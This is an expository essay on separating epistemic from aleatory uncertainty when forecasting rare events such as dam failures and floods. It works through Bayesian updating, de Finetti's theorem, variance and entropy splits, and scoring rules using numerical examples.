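# Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty in forecasts of rare events

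## Two kinds of uncertainty about a rare event

A forecast of a rare event, such as a dam failure, a great earthquake or a nuclear war, is usually given as a single probability, such as 1 percent a year. That number combines two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek word for knowledge, comes from not knowing enough, for instance about how often such events happen. Aleatory uncertainty, from *alea*, the Latin word for dice, is the randomness that would remain even if the forecaster knew the event's exact likelihood. Both ideas are nearly as old as probability theory. Fox and Ülkümen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, find both in the work of Blaise Pascal. Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, whose result would vary each time it was played. Soon afterwards, Pascal framed belief in God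 as a wager on a fact that is either true or false.

Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Paul, are assessing different dams, and each puts the risk of failure at 1 percent a year. Ruth's dam is of an old and common design. She has observed 10,000 dam-years of exposure, or opportunity for failure (one dam standing for one year is one dam-year), and 100 dams failed in that time. Paul's dam is the first of a new design, so he has to guess. He sees a 90 percent chance that the design is sound, in which case he expects a failure rate of 0.1 percent a year, and a 10 percent chance that the engineers overlooked a flaw in the foundations, in which case he expects a rate of 9.1 percent. Weighting each rate by the probability he assigns it gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 9.1 = 1 percent.

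Ruth can be fairly sure that her rate lies between 0.8 and 1.2 percent, so nearly all her uncertainty about next year is aleatory. Paul thinks the true rate is either 0.1 percent or 9 percent, and he might learn which from a good inspection of the foundations.

### Parameters, priors and Bayes' rule

Ruth and Paul use the same model, in which every dam of a given design has the same fixed chance of failing each year and dams fail independently of one another. The model's one parameter, a fixed but unknown number, is the yearly failure rate. A forecaster's prior is the probability distribution over the parameter before the forecaster sees new data, and the posterior is the distribution after the forecaster takes those data into account. Paul's prior allows only two values, 0.1 percent and 9.1 percent. The predictive probability is the single probability of the event found by averaging over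 everything the forecaster is unsure of. It is 1 percent for both forecasters.

Bayes' rule leads from the prior to the posterior. Take each possible value of the parameter, multiply its prior probability by the probability that this value gave to the data, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. In one line:

P(rate | data) = P(data | rate) × P(rate) / P(data)

Suppose one dam of each design fails in the coming year. Ruth now has 101 failures in 10,001 dam-years, so her forecast for the next dam rises from 1 percent to 1.01 percent. For Paul, the rule raises the probability of the flaw from 10 percent to 0.091 × 0.1 / 0.01, or 91 percent. His forecast for the next dam of the new design rises from 1 percent to 8.3 percent.

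Ruth and Paul may both be wrong about the model. Dams may weaken with age, or one flood may destroy several in the same valley. This is model uncertainty. It is also epistemic, but it concerns which model is right rather than the numbers within a model.

Estimates for rare events are especially sensitive to parameter errors, because a modest error can change a small probability by a large factor. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) works through a standard case in which a structure fails when the load exceeds its strength. The strength averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, and the load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow a normal distribution, the probability of failure is 0.27 percent. With an average strength of 45 instead of 50, a difference that a small set of material tests could easily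 miss, the same formula gives 1.0 percent, nearly four times as much.

### The covered coin

Aleatory uncertainty can become epistemic even when the people who are uncertain learn nothing about the outcome. The statistician David Spiegelhalter demonstrates this with a coin in *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024). He asks an audience for the probability of heads before he tosses it, and they readily answer 50–50. He then tosses the coin, peeks at it, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate, then grudgingly repeat their answer. Because the coin has landed, the only uncertainty left is the audience's ignorance of the result, which Spiegelhalter does not share. Sometimes he uses a two-headed coin to show that even the first answer depended on the audience's trust in him.

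Many forecasts of rare events depend partly on a fact that is already settled but unknown, like a covered coin. Whether Paul's dam has the flaw was settled when the designers finished their drawings, and only the water is left to chance. Fox and Ülkümen give a real case from April 2011, when Barack Obama decided to send troops to a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. Obama later described the evidence for bin Laden's presence as "a 55/45 situation", though bin Laden either was there or was not. Whether the raid would succeed was largely a matter of chance, since the same operation run several times would have succeeded on some nights and failed on others, for reasons such as a faulty helicopter.

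A forecaster can also know that their predictive probability is wrong as a description of the world. *Two faces of probability*, on the website Understanding Uncertainty, gives the classic example of a coin that someone knows is biased, but not in which direction. That person has no reason to favour either side on the next toss and should give heads a probability of one half, even though the coin's long-run frequency of heads is certainly not one half. Paul's 1 percent is the same kind of probability.

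### De Finetti's theorem

So far, we have assumed that dams and coins have a true rate that exists in the world and can be estimated. The Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti thought this belief was a superstition, and in 1931 he proved that forecasters can do without it.

He starts with exchangeability. A forecaster regards a series of trials as exchangeable if reordering the results would not change the probability they assign to the series, so that only the number of failures matters. This is a weaker assumption than independence. The essay *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* explains the difference with draws of coloured marbles. If the draws were truly independent, a hundred reds in a row would be no evidence about the next draw, but most people would by then expect red. Paul's beliefs about dams are also exchangeable but not independent. For two dams of the new design, A and B, he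 gives a probability of 0.92 percent to A failing while B stands, and the same to B failing while A stands, so the order is irrelevant to him. But he gives 0.083 percent to both failing, about eight times the 0.01 percent that independence would imply, because one failure would be evidence of the flaw.

De Finetti's representation theorem says that anyone whose beliefs about an endless series of yes-or-no trials are exchangeable must forecast exactly as if there were a fixed unknown rate, chance did the rest, and the forecaster had a probability distribution over the rate. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, puts it as a mixture of independent coin-tossing experiments. In symbols, for a particular series of n trials with k failures,

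P(series) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ)

where θ is the rate and μ is the forecaster's distribution over it. The part with θ is aleatory and μ is epistemic. So the split follows from a symmetry in the forecaster's own beliefs, and a person who thinks objective chance is nonsense can use it with a clear conscience.

Philosophers disagree about what else the theorem shows. Spiegelhalter concludes that probability probably does not exist in the everyday world, but that it is often useful to act as if it does. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*, objects that de Finetti never thought of probability as a useful fiction. On Costa's reading, de Finetti rejected only objective chance, and held that anyone who wants consistent beliefs must follow the rules of probability. Daniel Herrmann, who co-wrote the marble essay, grants that some theories of quantum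 physics have chance built in and that the theorem does not rule such chances out. Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's Gambit*, notes that the attempt to explain chance away is not widely accepted. Forecasters do not need to settle this dispute, because all sides would do the same calculations.

The condition about order is more worrying. Schwarz doubts that rational beliefs should treat order as irrelevant, and for many rare events they plainly should not. Someone who thinks that dams weaken with age, or that floods are getting worse, will care a great deal whether the failures came early or late in the record. The series must also be long. If both marbles are drawn from a bag holding one red and one black, their order is irrelevant, but the draws cannot be modeled as independent with an unknown rate, because any such model gives some probability to drawing two reds or two blacks, and both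 are impossible.

### Is any uncertainty really aleatory?

A determinist would object that all uncertainty about dams is epistemic, which would leave the aleatory category empty. On this view, a tossed coin obeys the laws of mechanics, and anyone who knew its speed, its spin and the surface below could predict the face. The 50 percent therefore measures ignorance. The same goes for the rain above Ruth's dam and the clay beneath it. Quantum events may be an exception, though Spiegelhalter thinks their influence on everyday events is negligible.

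The standard reply comes from structural engineering. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. The coin then counts as aleatory for a gambler and could count as epistemic for a physicist with a high-speed camera, and the two need not disagree about determinism. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, likewise argue that the distinction is unambiguous only inside a given model and that where it falls depends on the experiments available.

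Suppose a firm begins to sell a sensor that detects seepage, and that seeping dams fail far more often than dry ones. Before the sensor went on sale, the uncertainty in Ruth's 1 percent forecast was almost entirely aleatory. Now part of it is epistemic, because she could buy sensors to find out which dams are seeping. The dams haven't changed, and her forecast for each one is still 1 percent until she reads its sensor.

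This reply answers the determinist, but it also means that two competent analysts with different models can divide the same forecast differently, and no measurement on the dam will show which of them is right. Analysts at PNNL, a US national laboratory, had this problem in a safety study that used a deterministic physical model, where it was hard to say whether an uncertain input was epistemic or aleatory. They cite a common view in the field that the ambiguity is unimportant as long as it does not change the conclusions relevant to decisions, and they set out to test whether it changes them. That seems the right test. Because the division depends on the model, a statement such as "80 percent of this uncertainty is epistemic" means little until its author names the model.

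Some engineers only partly accept Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's view. Li and colleagues cite them with approval but still describe aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure, which more data cannot change, and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer. They also complain that many authors continue to mix the two in their calculations. Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*, report that after more than fifty years researchers in their field still disagree about whether a failure probability is an observable frequency or a degree of belief.

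Another objection is to using probability to represent ignorance at all. *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* faults the Bayesian school for describing every uncertainty by a single probability distribution, which blurs natural variability with missing information. Paul's "one in ten" for the flaw does seem too exact. Some analysts would rather state only a lower and an upper bound, 0.1 to 9.1 percent. But as Li and colleagues point out, bounds have no built-in method for updating on new data. A Bayesian prior does, which is a large advantage in a subject that is mostly about how new evidence should change a forecast. Risk analysts also often keep the two uncertainties visible by putting them in separate layers of one calculation.

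### How people sort the two in practice

People distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty from an early age, without training. Fox and Ülkümen describe an experiment by Robinson and colleagues in which children aged four to six had to catch a block that would come through an orange or a green door, depending on its colour. Most children put a tray under each door if the experimenter had not yet drawn the block from a bag, but only one tray, under their best guess, if the experimenter had drawn it and kept it hidden. Adults would rather guess a die roll before the throw than after it, though they know no less afterwards. In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016) found that people tend to say they are "sure" or "confident" about things they could know, and to speak of a "chance" when something seems random.

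How people sort uncertainty into these two kinds affects the probabilities they give. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, began with a small demonstration on 75 basketball fans. Some fans estimated the chance that the Chicago Bulls would beat the Detroit Pistons on March 21st, and their average answer was 72 percent. Others answered the same question after being reminded that the teams would also meet on two other dates, and their average was 63 percent. The reminder contained no news about either team, but it presented the game as one of a series, which makes people think of luck.

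Four larger studies followed. In each, the researchers measured how extreme a judgment was by its distance from 50 percent. In most of them, participants also rated on a seven-point scale how knowable, as opposed to random, the matter seemed.

| Study | Participants and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 fans judged 28 games of a college basketball tournament | Each extra point of "knowable" went with judgments 3.7 percentage points more extreme |
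| 2 | 205 people answered questions from 12 fields, from ocean sizes to soccer | Fields that seemed more knowable drew more extreme judgments (correlation 0.91) |
| 3 | 199 people judged which of two US cities was warmer | Judgments about last year's average were 4.8 points more extreme than those about an arbitrary day |
| 4 | 100 students looked for a pattern in a string of letters, or guessed at what they took for a random one, then judged city temperatures | The pattern-seekers' judgments were 2.9 points more extreme |

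The fourth study comes closest to showing cause, because everyone judged the same cities and only the warm-up differed. But it is also the weakest part of the evidence, because the warm-up was supposed to work by making the weather seem more knowable, and the students' ratings of knowability showed only a small, statistically insignificant difference between the groups.

Tannenbaum and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). They found no reliable relation between the score and how knowable people thought the events were, because two effects roughly cancelled. People who saw the games or the weather as knowable had worse calibration, meaning that their stated percentages were further from how often the events happened. They also had better resolution, meaning that they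 separated likely events from unlikely ones more sharply. Their more extreme forecasts improved their scores on easy questions and worsened them on hard ones.

None of these tasks involved a disaster, so applying their results to rare events is an inference. For a rare event, the extreme answer is a probability close to zero. A forecaster who thinks an expert could see a catastrophe coming, and who sees nothing coming, will be tempted to give that answer. Three experiments in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* point to a related danger. Participants spread their forecasts about as widely as the real outcomes varied, but failed to spread them further to allow for their own ignorance about where the distribution lay. They knew they were ignorant but didn't know how to account for it. Someone in Paul's position who made that mistake would forecast 0.1 percent, the rate for a sound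 design, and ignore the possibility of a flaw.

### When the split matters for a decision

The distinction is most clearly useful for deciding whether to buy information. Suppose a failure would cost $100 million, and strengthening a dam for $2 million would remove the coming year's risk. At a 1 percent chance of failure, the expected loss is $1 million, so neither forecaster should strengthen. Suppose also that an engineer could inspect the foundations and determine whether they have the flaw. Paul would then strengthen only if the engineer found it, and his expected cost would fall to $0.29 million (a tenth of $2 million, plus nine tenths of the $0.1 million expected loss on a sound dam). The inspection is therefore worth up to $0.71 million to him. It is worth nothing to Ruth because she already knows her rate.

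The distinction also affects how long a decision should stand without review. If Paul's dam stands for ten years without trouble, Bayes' rule lowers his forecast from 1 percent to 0.47 percent, while ten quiet years at one of Ruth's dams leave hers at 0.999 percent. An insurer could safely offer Ruth a fixed premium for a decade, but in a contract with Paul, both sides would benefit from a review clause.

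The difference is largest for anyone exposed to many similar risks at once. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen regard this as the more important reason for classifying uncertainty correctly. Epistemic uncertainty can make otherwise separate random events depend on one another, because the same unknown affects all of them. An insurer that covers 100 dams for a year should expect one failure on average, whether the dams are of Ruth's design or Paul's. The chance of five or more failures is about 0.3 percent with Ruth's dams but 9.6 percent with Paul's. Either all of Paul's dams share the flaw or none has it, so insuring more of them would not spread the risk. Paul's dams also have an 81 percent chance of a year without failures, compared with 37 percent for Ruth's, so an insurer that looked only at its good years would underestimate the risk.

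The distinction between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty doesn't matter for a single bet that nobody will repeat or revise. A ticket that pays $100 if one particular dam fails this year is worth $1 to both Ruth and Paul, because its value depends only on the predictive probability, which is 1% for each of them. People often don't reason this way. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a player wins by correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of them. Most people strongly prefer the urn with the known mix, whichever colour they name, though they have no reason to think their chances are worse with the other. Tannenbaum (2018) found that this aversion to the unknown mix is stronger when the uncertainty seems knowable and weaker when it seems random. The aversion may also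 depend on comparing the two urns. Fox and Ülkümen cite an experiment in which separate groups each priced only one of the urns, and the preference for the known mix shrank or disappeared.

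## How the split is calculated and what new data do to it

To say how much of a forecast's uncertainty is epistemic, a forecaster needs a measure of uncertainty that divides into two parts. The usual choice is variance, the average squared distance between an outcome and its expected value. For any outcome Y that depends on an unknown parameter θ,

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

The law of total variance splits the variance of the outcome, Var(Y), into E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ]). The first term is the aleatory part, which is how much the outcome would vary if one particular value of the parameter θ were true, averaged over all the values the forecaster thinks possible. The second is the epistemic part, which measures how far the expected outcome moves from one possible value of the parameter to another. The epistemic share is the second term divided by the total. *Uncertainty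 in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) recommends the law because Bayesians and their opponents can both use it.

Paul's 1 percent forecast averages a likely failure rate of 0.1 percent and an unlikely one of 9.1 percent. If a failure counts as 1 and a year without one as 0, the epistemic part of the variance is 0.9 × (0.001 − 0.01)² + 0.1 × (0.091 − 0.01)², or 0.00073. The total variance of a yes-or-no event with probability m is m(1 − m), which is 0.0099 here. The epistemic share is therefore only 7.4 percent, which seems very low for someone whose two candidate rates differ by a factor of 91.

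### Why variance hides ignorance about rare events

Forecasters often describe an unknown probability p with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and using it is roughly equivalent to having already seen a events and b non-events. After k events in n new trials, forecasters add the k events to a and the n − k non-events to b, so Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

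How much a record should change a forecast depends on how many earlier observations the prior is worth. Keller, Parent and Pasanisi (2010), in *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis*, compare two records that look the same. In the first, a coin known to be fair lands heads in seven of eight tosses. The chance of heads on the next toss is still one half, because knowing that the coin is fair is like having a huge number of earlier tosses, and eight more don't change the forecast. In the second, a factory tests eight light bulbs and seven work, so a natural forecast for the ninth is 7/8. That forecast follows from a Beta(a, b) prior with a and b both zero, which is worth no earlier observations. Starting instead from Beta(1, 1), which treats every probability as equally likely, gives 8/10.

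The variance of a Beta distribution is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1), where m is its mean. Dividing by the total variance, m(1 − m), leaves a very short formula for the epistemic share of a single yes-or-no trial:

epistemic share = 1/(a + b + 1)

A third forecaster, Clara, is forecasting whether a flood will overtop a levee (an embankment along a river) in the coming year. Her distribution is Beta(1, 99), so her forecast is 1 percent, the same as Ruth's and Paul's. Her epistemic share is 1/101, or about 1 percent. Yet her 90 percent interval for the yearly probability runs from 0.05 to 3.0 percent, so the upper end is nearly 60 times the lower end.

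The epistemic share is small because variance is based on squared deviations. The outcome is either 0 or 1, and a 1 is so far from the expected value of 0.01 that chance alone contributes a variance of about 0.01. Clara's uncertainty about the probability has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 0.01, so it contributes a variance of only about 0.0001. In general, the epistemic share for a rare event is roughly the forecast probability times the square of the relative uncertainty, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If Clara were just as unsure, in relative terms, about an event with a chance of 1 in 10,000, her epistemic share would be 0.01 percent. A reader could wrongly take the remaining 99.99 percent, which is aleatory, to mean that she knows the rate well.

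The rate of a rare event is better given as an interval, such as "1 percent a year, with a 90 percent range of 0.05 to 3 percent". Keller and colleagues point out that people who estimate small probabilities usually care about the order of magnitude, and an interval shows this directly. According to the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee similarly wanted earthquake-hazard analysts to keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate and show users the epistemic part in full, even though handling uncertainty would then take up "much if not most of the effort" of a study.

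### Forecasts over many years

The epistemic share of the uncertainty grows when the forecast covers a longer period. The standard model for counting rare events is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate λ. If λ is unknown, a convenient prior is the Gamma(a, b) distribution, which has mean a/b and variance a/b². This prior is equivalent to having already observed a events in b years. After t more years with k events, it becomes Gamma(a + k, b + t).

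Suppose the forecast is for the number of events in the next T years. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so if the forecaster knew λ, both would be λT. Averaging over the Gamma distribution gives the aleatory part, and the variance of λT gives the epistemic part:

aleatory part = aT/b

epistemic part = aT²/b²

epistemic share = T/(b + T)

After t more years of observation, b becomes b + t and the share becomes T/(b + t + T). The share does not depend on the number of events, because both parts of the variance are proportional to the forecast rate.

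Clara's beliefs about the levee are now Gamma(1, 100), so she expects one flood per century on average.

| Horizon | Expected floods | Standard deviation from chance | Standard deviation from not knowing the rate | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 30 years | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 23% |
| 100 years | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10,000 years | 100 | 10 | 100 | 99% |

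Over a long period, lucky and unlucky years largely offset each other, so the spread from chance grows only with the square root of the horizon. The unknown rate is the same every year, so if Clara has set it too low, the error accumulates over all 10,000 years. If she first watches the levee for another century, the epistemic shares for the next 1, 30 and 100 years fall to 0.5, 13 and 33 percent.

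Physicists sometimes treat the shrinking error bar on a Poisson rate as aleatory because it comes from random counts. Haußmann and colleagues class it as epistemic because it concerns the estimate of a parameter, not the randomness of each event. Clara's table follows their convention.

The unknown rate links Clara's forecasts for different years, just as the possible flaw linked Paul's forecasts for different dams. Broccardo, Mignan and colleagues (2017) dealt with the same kind of link in *Hierarchical Bayesian modeling of fluid-induced seismicity*, where they forecast the small earthquakes that engineers cause by pumping fluid underground. They fitted a Poisson model to six such projects and found that the ground's response to a given flow of fluid differed between sites by a factor of about 300. They used this spread as the prior for a new project, and updated it with the project's own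 earthquakes once pumping began. Before pumping begins, the new site's response is uncertain, so each early earthquake would be evidence about all the later ones.

### The chance of at least one event

People who live behind a levee may care less about the number of floods than about whether there will be any. For a given rate, the chance of no flood in T years is e^(−λT). Averaging this over a Gamma distribution gives (b/(b + T))^a, so

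P(at least one event in T years) = 1 − (b/(b + T))^a

Clara should give a 50 percent chance to at least one flood in 100 years. If she treated her average rate of 1 percent as the true one, she would get 1 − e^(−1), or 63 percent. The expected number of floods is one in both calculations, but allowing for uncertainty about the rate concentrates them in the cases where the rate is high. The chance of five or more floods in the century is 3.1 percent if Clara allows for this uncertainty and 0.4 percent if she doesn't. The relative gap widens with time. Over 1,000 years, she should give a 9 percent chance to no flood at all, while treating the average rate as the true one gives 0.005 percent.

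Broccardo and colleagues calculate the Poisson probability separately for each possible set of parameters, then average the results. They warn against averaging the rate first, which is easier but treats an unknown shared by all events as if it took a new value for each one.

*Including Epistemic Uncertainty in Engineering Decision Making*, a conference paper on structural design, reports that epistemic uncertainty can also raise the probability of failure, especially when data are scarce or failure is very unlikely. The structure in the previous section had an average strength of 50 units and a 0.27 percent chance of failure. If the average strength is itself uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5, the chance of failure rises to 0.58 percent, because a weaker average adds more to the risk than an equally stronger one takes away. Uncertainty about the flood rate instead lowers the probability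 of a flood in Clara's century, because a flood is already likely and a higher rate can raise the probability only a little.

### When chance does not average out

The pattern in Clara's table depends on one year's flood not causing the next. In an epidemic, though, each infected person can infect others, so chance differences early on can grow. Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty*, modeled an outbreak as a branching process, in which each patient infects a random number of others at random times. They found that the variance of future cases grows with the square of the expected number, so the spread of outcomes doesn't shrink relative to the expected number as the epidemic gets larger. In one simulation, the range of possible outcomes was wide even though they knew every parameter exactly.

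They argue that most epidemic forecasts wrongly include only the epistemic part. Clara was tempted to make the opposite mistake and treat her rate as known. To test how much this matters, they fitted their model to daily cases from the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong and forecast its course from day 60, with the infection rate held constant at either end of its 95 percent interval. The range that allowed only for uncertainty about the rate included the actual outcome, but the full uncertainty, with random transmission added, was 1.3 times larger. Over the whole outbreak, their pessimistic scenario included both early extinction and an epidemic more than six times the size of the real one.

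A factor of 1.3 is a fairly modest correction, and it comes from one outbreak when cases were declining. The size of the random part also comes from the model rather than from observation, because an epidemic happens only once, as Penn and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a health ministry planning hospital beds would want to know about the sixfold case.

### Quiet years and surprises

Suppose that the true flood rate at Clara's levee never changes. Each year without a flood still lowers her forecast, which is a/(b + t) after t quiet years. It starts at 1 percent and falls to 0.91 percent after 10 years, 0.67 percent after 50 and 0.5 percent after 100. Someone who read her forecasts in order might think that the levee was getting safer. But the river is the same, and Clara has only been ruling out the higher rates. (In models where pressure builds up between events, as in some earthquake forecasts,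 the forecast can rise with quiet time instead.)

Clara can't lower her forecast in advance just because she expects a quiet year. She gives a 99 percent chance to a year with no flood, which would take her forecast from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, and about a 1 percent chance to a year with one flood, which would take it to 1.98 percent. Once she includes the tiny chance of several floods, her average future forecast is still exactly 1 percent. A good forecaster of rare events will therefore usually make a long run of small decreases broken by an occasional large jump, and in this model the forecast is lowest just before the event.

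Data can also make someone less certain. If a flood comes in the first year, Clara's distribution changes from Gamma(1, 100) to Gamma(2, 101), and the standard deviation of the rate rises from 0.010 to 0.014. It would then take about 40 years without a flood to bring it back to 0.010. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) note that, for any measure of uncertainty based on a decision-maker's expected loss, the reduction in uncertainty depends on exactly which data arrive and can be negative.

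On average, though, data reduce the variance of the rate. The proof is one line, and uses the law of total variance again, this time on the rate itself:

Var(λ) = E[Var(λ | data)] + Var(E[λ | data]) ≥ E[Var(λ | data)]

The inequality holds because a variance is never negative. One year of data from the levee reduces the variance by only 1 percent on average. A year without a flood lowers it by 2 percent and a year with one flood raises it by 96 percent, but years without floods are far more common.

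Whether the flood made Clara more uncertain depends on the scale. Her 90 percent range was 0.05 to 3.0 percent before the flood and is 0.35 to 4.7 percent after it. The new range is wider in percentage points, but its top is only 13 times its bottom, down from nearly 60 times. Orders of magnitude are probably the better scale for rare events, and on that scale the flood made her much less uncertain.

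The one-line proof applies to the variance of the parameter, and it doesn't guarantee that the epistemic part of a forecast will fall on average in every model. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample with two fair coins, both tossed out of sight. The face of coin A is the unknown parameter, and the face of coin B is the outcome to forecast. Learning how A landed would not help predict B, so the uncertainty about B is entirely aleatory. Then a reliable witness reports that the coins match. B is still equally likely to be heads or tails, but learning A would settle it, so the uncertainty about B is now entirely epistemic.

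Clara's model rules this out, because in it past floods help predict future ones only by providing information about the rate. The witness's report links the two coins directly. Young also proves that some ignorance remains no matter how much data comes from the same source.

### What a short record can establish

The simplest record of a rare event is one in which it has never happened. If the probability per trial is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance is 5 percent when np is about 3. So after n trials without an event, a forecaster can say with 95 percent confidence that

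p < 3/n

A hundred quiet years rule out yearly probabilities above 3 percent at that level of confidence. Ruling out probabilities above 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 quiet years, or one quiet year at each of 30,000 similar levees. A Bayesian who starts by treating all probabilities as equally likely gets almost the same bound after n quiet years, 3/(n + 1). Clara's prior counts as 100 years already observed, so her bound is 3/(100 + n).

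The bound is only an upper limit. A rate of 1/n and a rate a thousand times smaller would both make a quiet record unsurprising, so the record can't distinguish them well. However many quiet years accumulate, both ends of Clara's 90 percent range keep falling, but the top stays nearly 60 times the bottom because of the shape of her prior.

Events do narrow it. A Poisson count of k has a standard deviation of about √k, so the relative error of the estimated rate is about

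√k/k = 1/√k

The standard error is 50 percent of the estimated rate after 4 events, 20 percent after 25 and 10 percent after 100. Ruth's record of 100 failures let her put her rate between 0.8 and 1.2 percent, two standard errors either side of 1 percent. Halving the error takes four times as many events, and for a once-a-century flood on one river, 100 events would take about 10,000 years. Keller and colleagues say that statisticians usually regard 40 observations as enough for the standard large-sample formulas, but that industrial risk studies often have very few, as with a plane losing its steering.

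If Ruth divides her dams into 25 equal groups by age and material to make more specific forecasts, each group will have about 4 failures, and the relative error for a group will be about 50 percent instead of 10. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off in general terms. Collecting more cases reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty. Measuring more features of each case reduces aleatory uncertainty on average, if the features are informative, but typically increases epistemic uncertainty. So Ruth's grouping is worthwhile only if the groups' failure rates differ by more than the extra error.

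### Measuring the split in bits

Variance is not the only measure that divides in two. Machine-learning researchers more often use entropy, which for a yes-or-no event with probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certainty. The corresponding split is

H(Y) = H(Y | θ) + I(Y; θ)

The conditional entropy H(Y | θ) is the average uncertainty about Y that would remain if the forecaster learned the parameter θ, and it counts as aleatory. The mutual information I(Y; θ) is how much learning θ would reduce uncertainty about Y on average, and it counts as epistemic. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes entropy as arguably the most common approach in machine learning.

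Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the choice between variance and entropy follows from the penalty for forecast errors. Variance is the matching measure of uncertainty if the penalty is the squared error of a single predicted number, and entropy is the match if the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

For rare events, the two can differ a great deal:

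| Forecaster | What they believe about the yearly rate | Epistemic share by variance | Epistemic share by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90% range of 0.84% to 1.17% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Clara | 90% range of 0.05% to 3.0% | 1% | 7.5% |
| Paul | 0.1% or 9.1% | 7.4% | 33% |

All three forecast 1 percent. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) explains that the two measures roughly agree when the outcomes follow something like a normal distribution whose width hardly depends on the parameter. The outcomes of a rare yes-or-no event don't follow such a distribution. As events become rarer, the epistemic share also falls more slowly when measured by entropy than by variance. If the event were 100 times less likely and Clara were just as unsure in relative terms, her share by variance would fall from 1 to 0.01 percent, but her share by entropy would fall only from 7.5 to about 4 percent.

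Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) criticize the entropy-based split in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They consider a learner who regards every probability of a coin landing heads, from 0 to 1, as equally likely, which is the usual way to represent complete ignorance. The formula gives this learner 0.72 bits of aleatory uncertainty and only 0.28 bits of epistemic, though one would expect almost all of it to be epistemic. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of one bit for a learner who is sure that the coin has either two heads or two tails, even though this learner knows more than the first. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information, which is the formula's epistemic part, measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

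*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) defends the high value for the two extremes, arguing that the uncertainty that matters is about the outcome rather than the parameter. Heiss and colleagues think that both learners should count as very uncertain and that it seldom matters which is more so. The disagreement comes partly from using one word for two quantities. Mutual information measures how much learning the rate would help to predict the next event. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, learning the rate would settle the next toss, so the maximum seems right for someone deciding whether to pay for an inspection. Mutual information is a poor measure of how little a person knows about the rate, and an interval is better for that.

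A more serious criticism, from Wimmer and colleagues, is that the calculated aleatory part is only the learner's current estimate of the true randomness, so it depends on what the learner knows. In their experiments with image classifiers, this estimate fell as the training data grew in three cases out of four, when it should have approached the true value from below. Variance has the same problem. Over T years, the aleatory part of Clara's variance equals her forecast rate times T, so it falls in every quiet year although the river is as random as before. Bickford Smith and colleagues add that mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and that this estimate can be far off when there are few data so far.

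### What a score can detect

The result of a single forecast can't show whether a forecaster has judged the split correctly. If Ruth and Paul each give a 1 percent chance that the dam will fail, each gets a Brier score of 0.0001 if it stands and 0.98 if it fails. The score depends only on the outcome and the predictive probability, not on how the forecaster arrived at that probability.

The judge could instead ask Ruth and Paul to report a whole distribution for the failure rate and score that. But Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) found in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that no scoring rule seems to reward people for reporting such a distribution honestly. The judge observes only whether a dam fails, and Ruth and Paul both give that a 1 percent chance, so any report has the same expected score for Ruth as for Paul. If a rule made Ruth's true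 distribution her best report, it would therefore be Paul's best report too.

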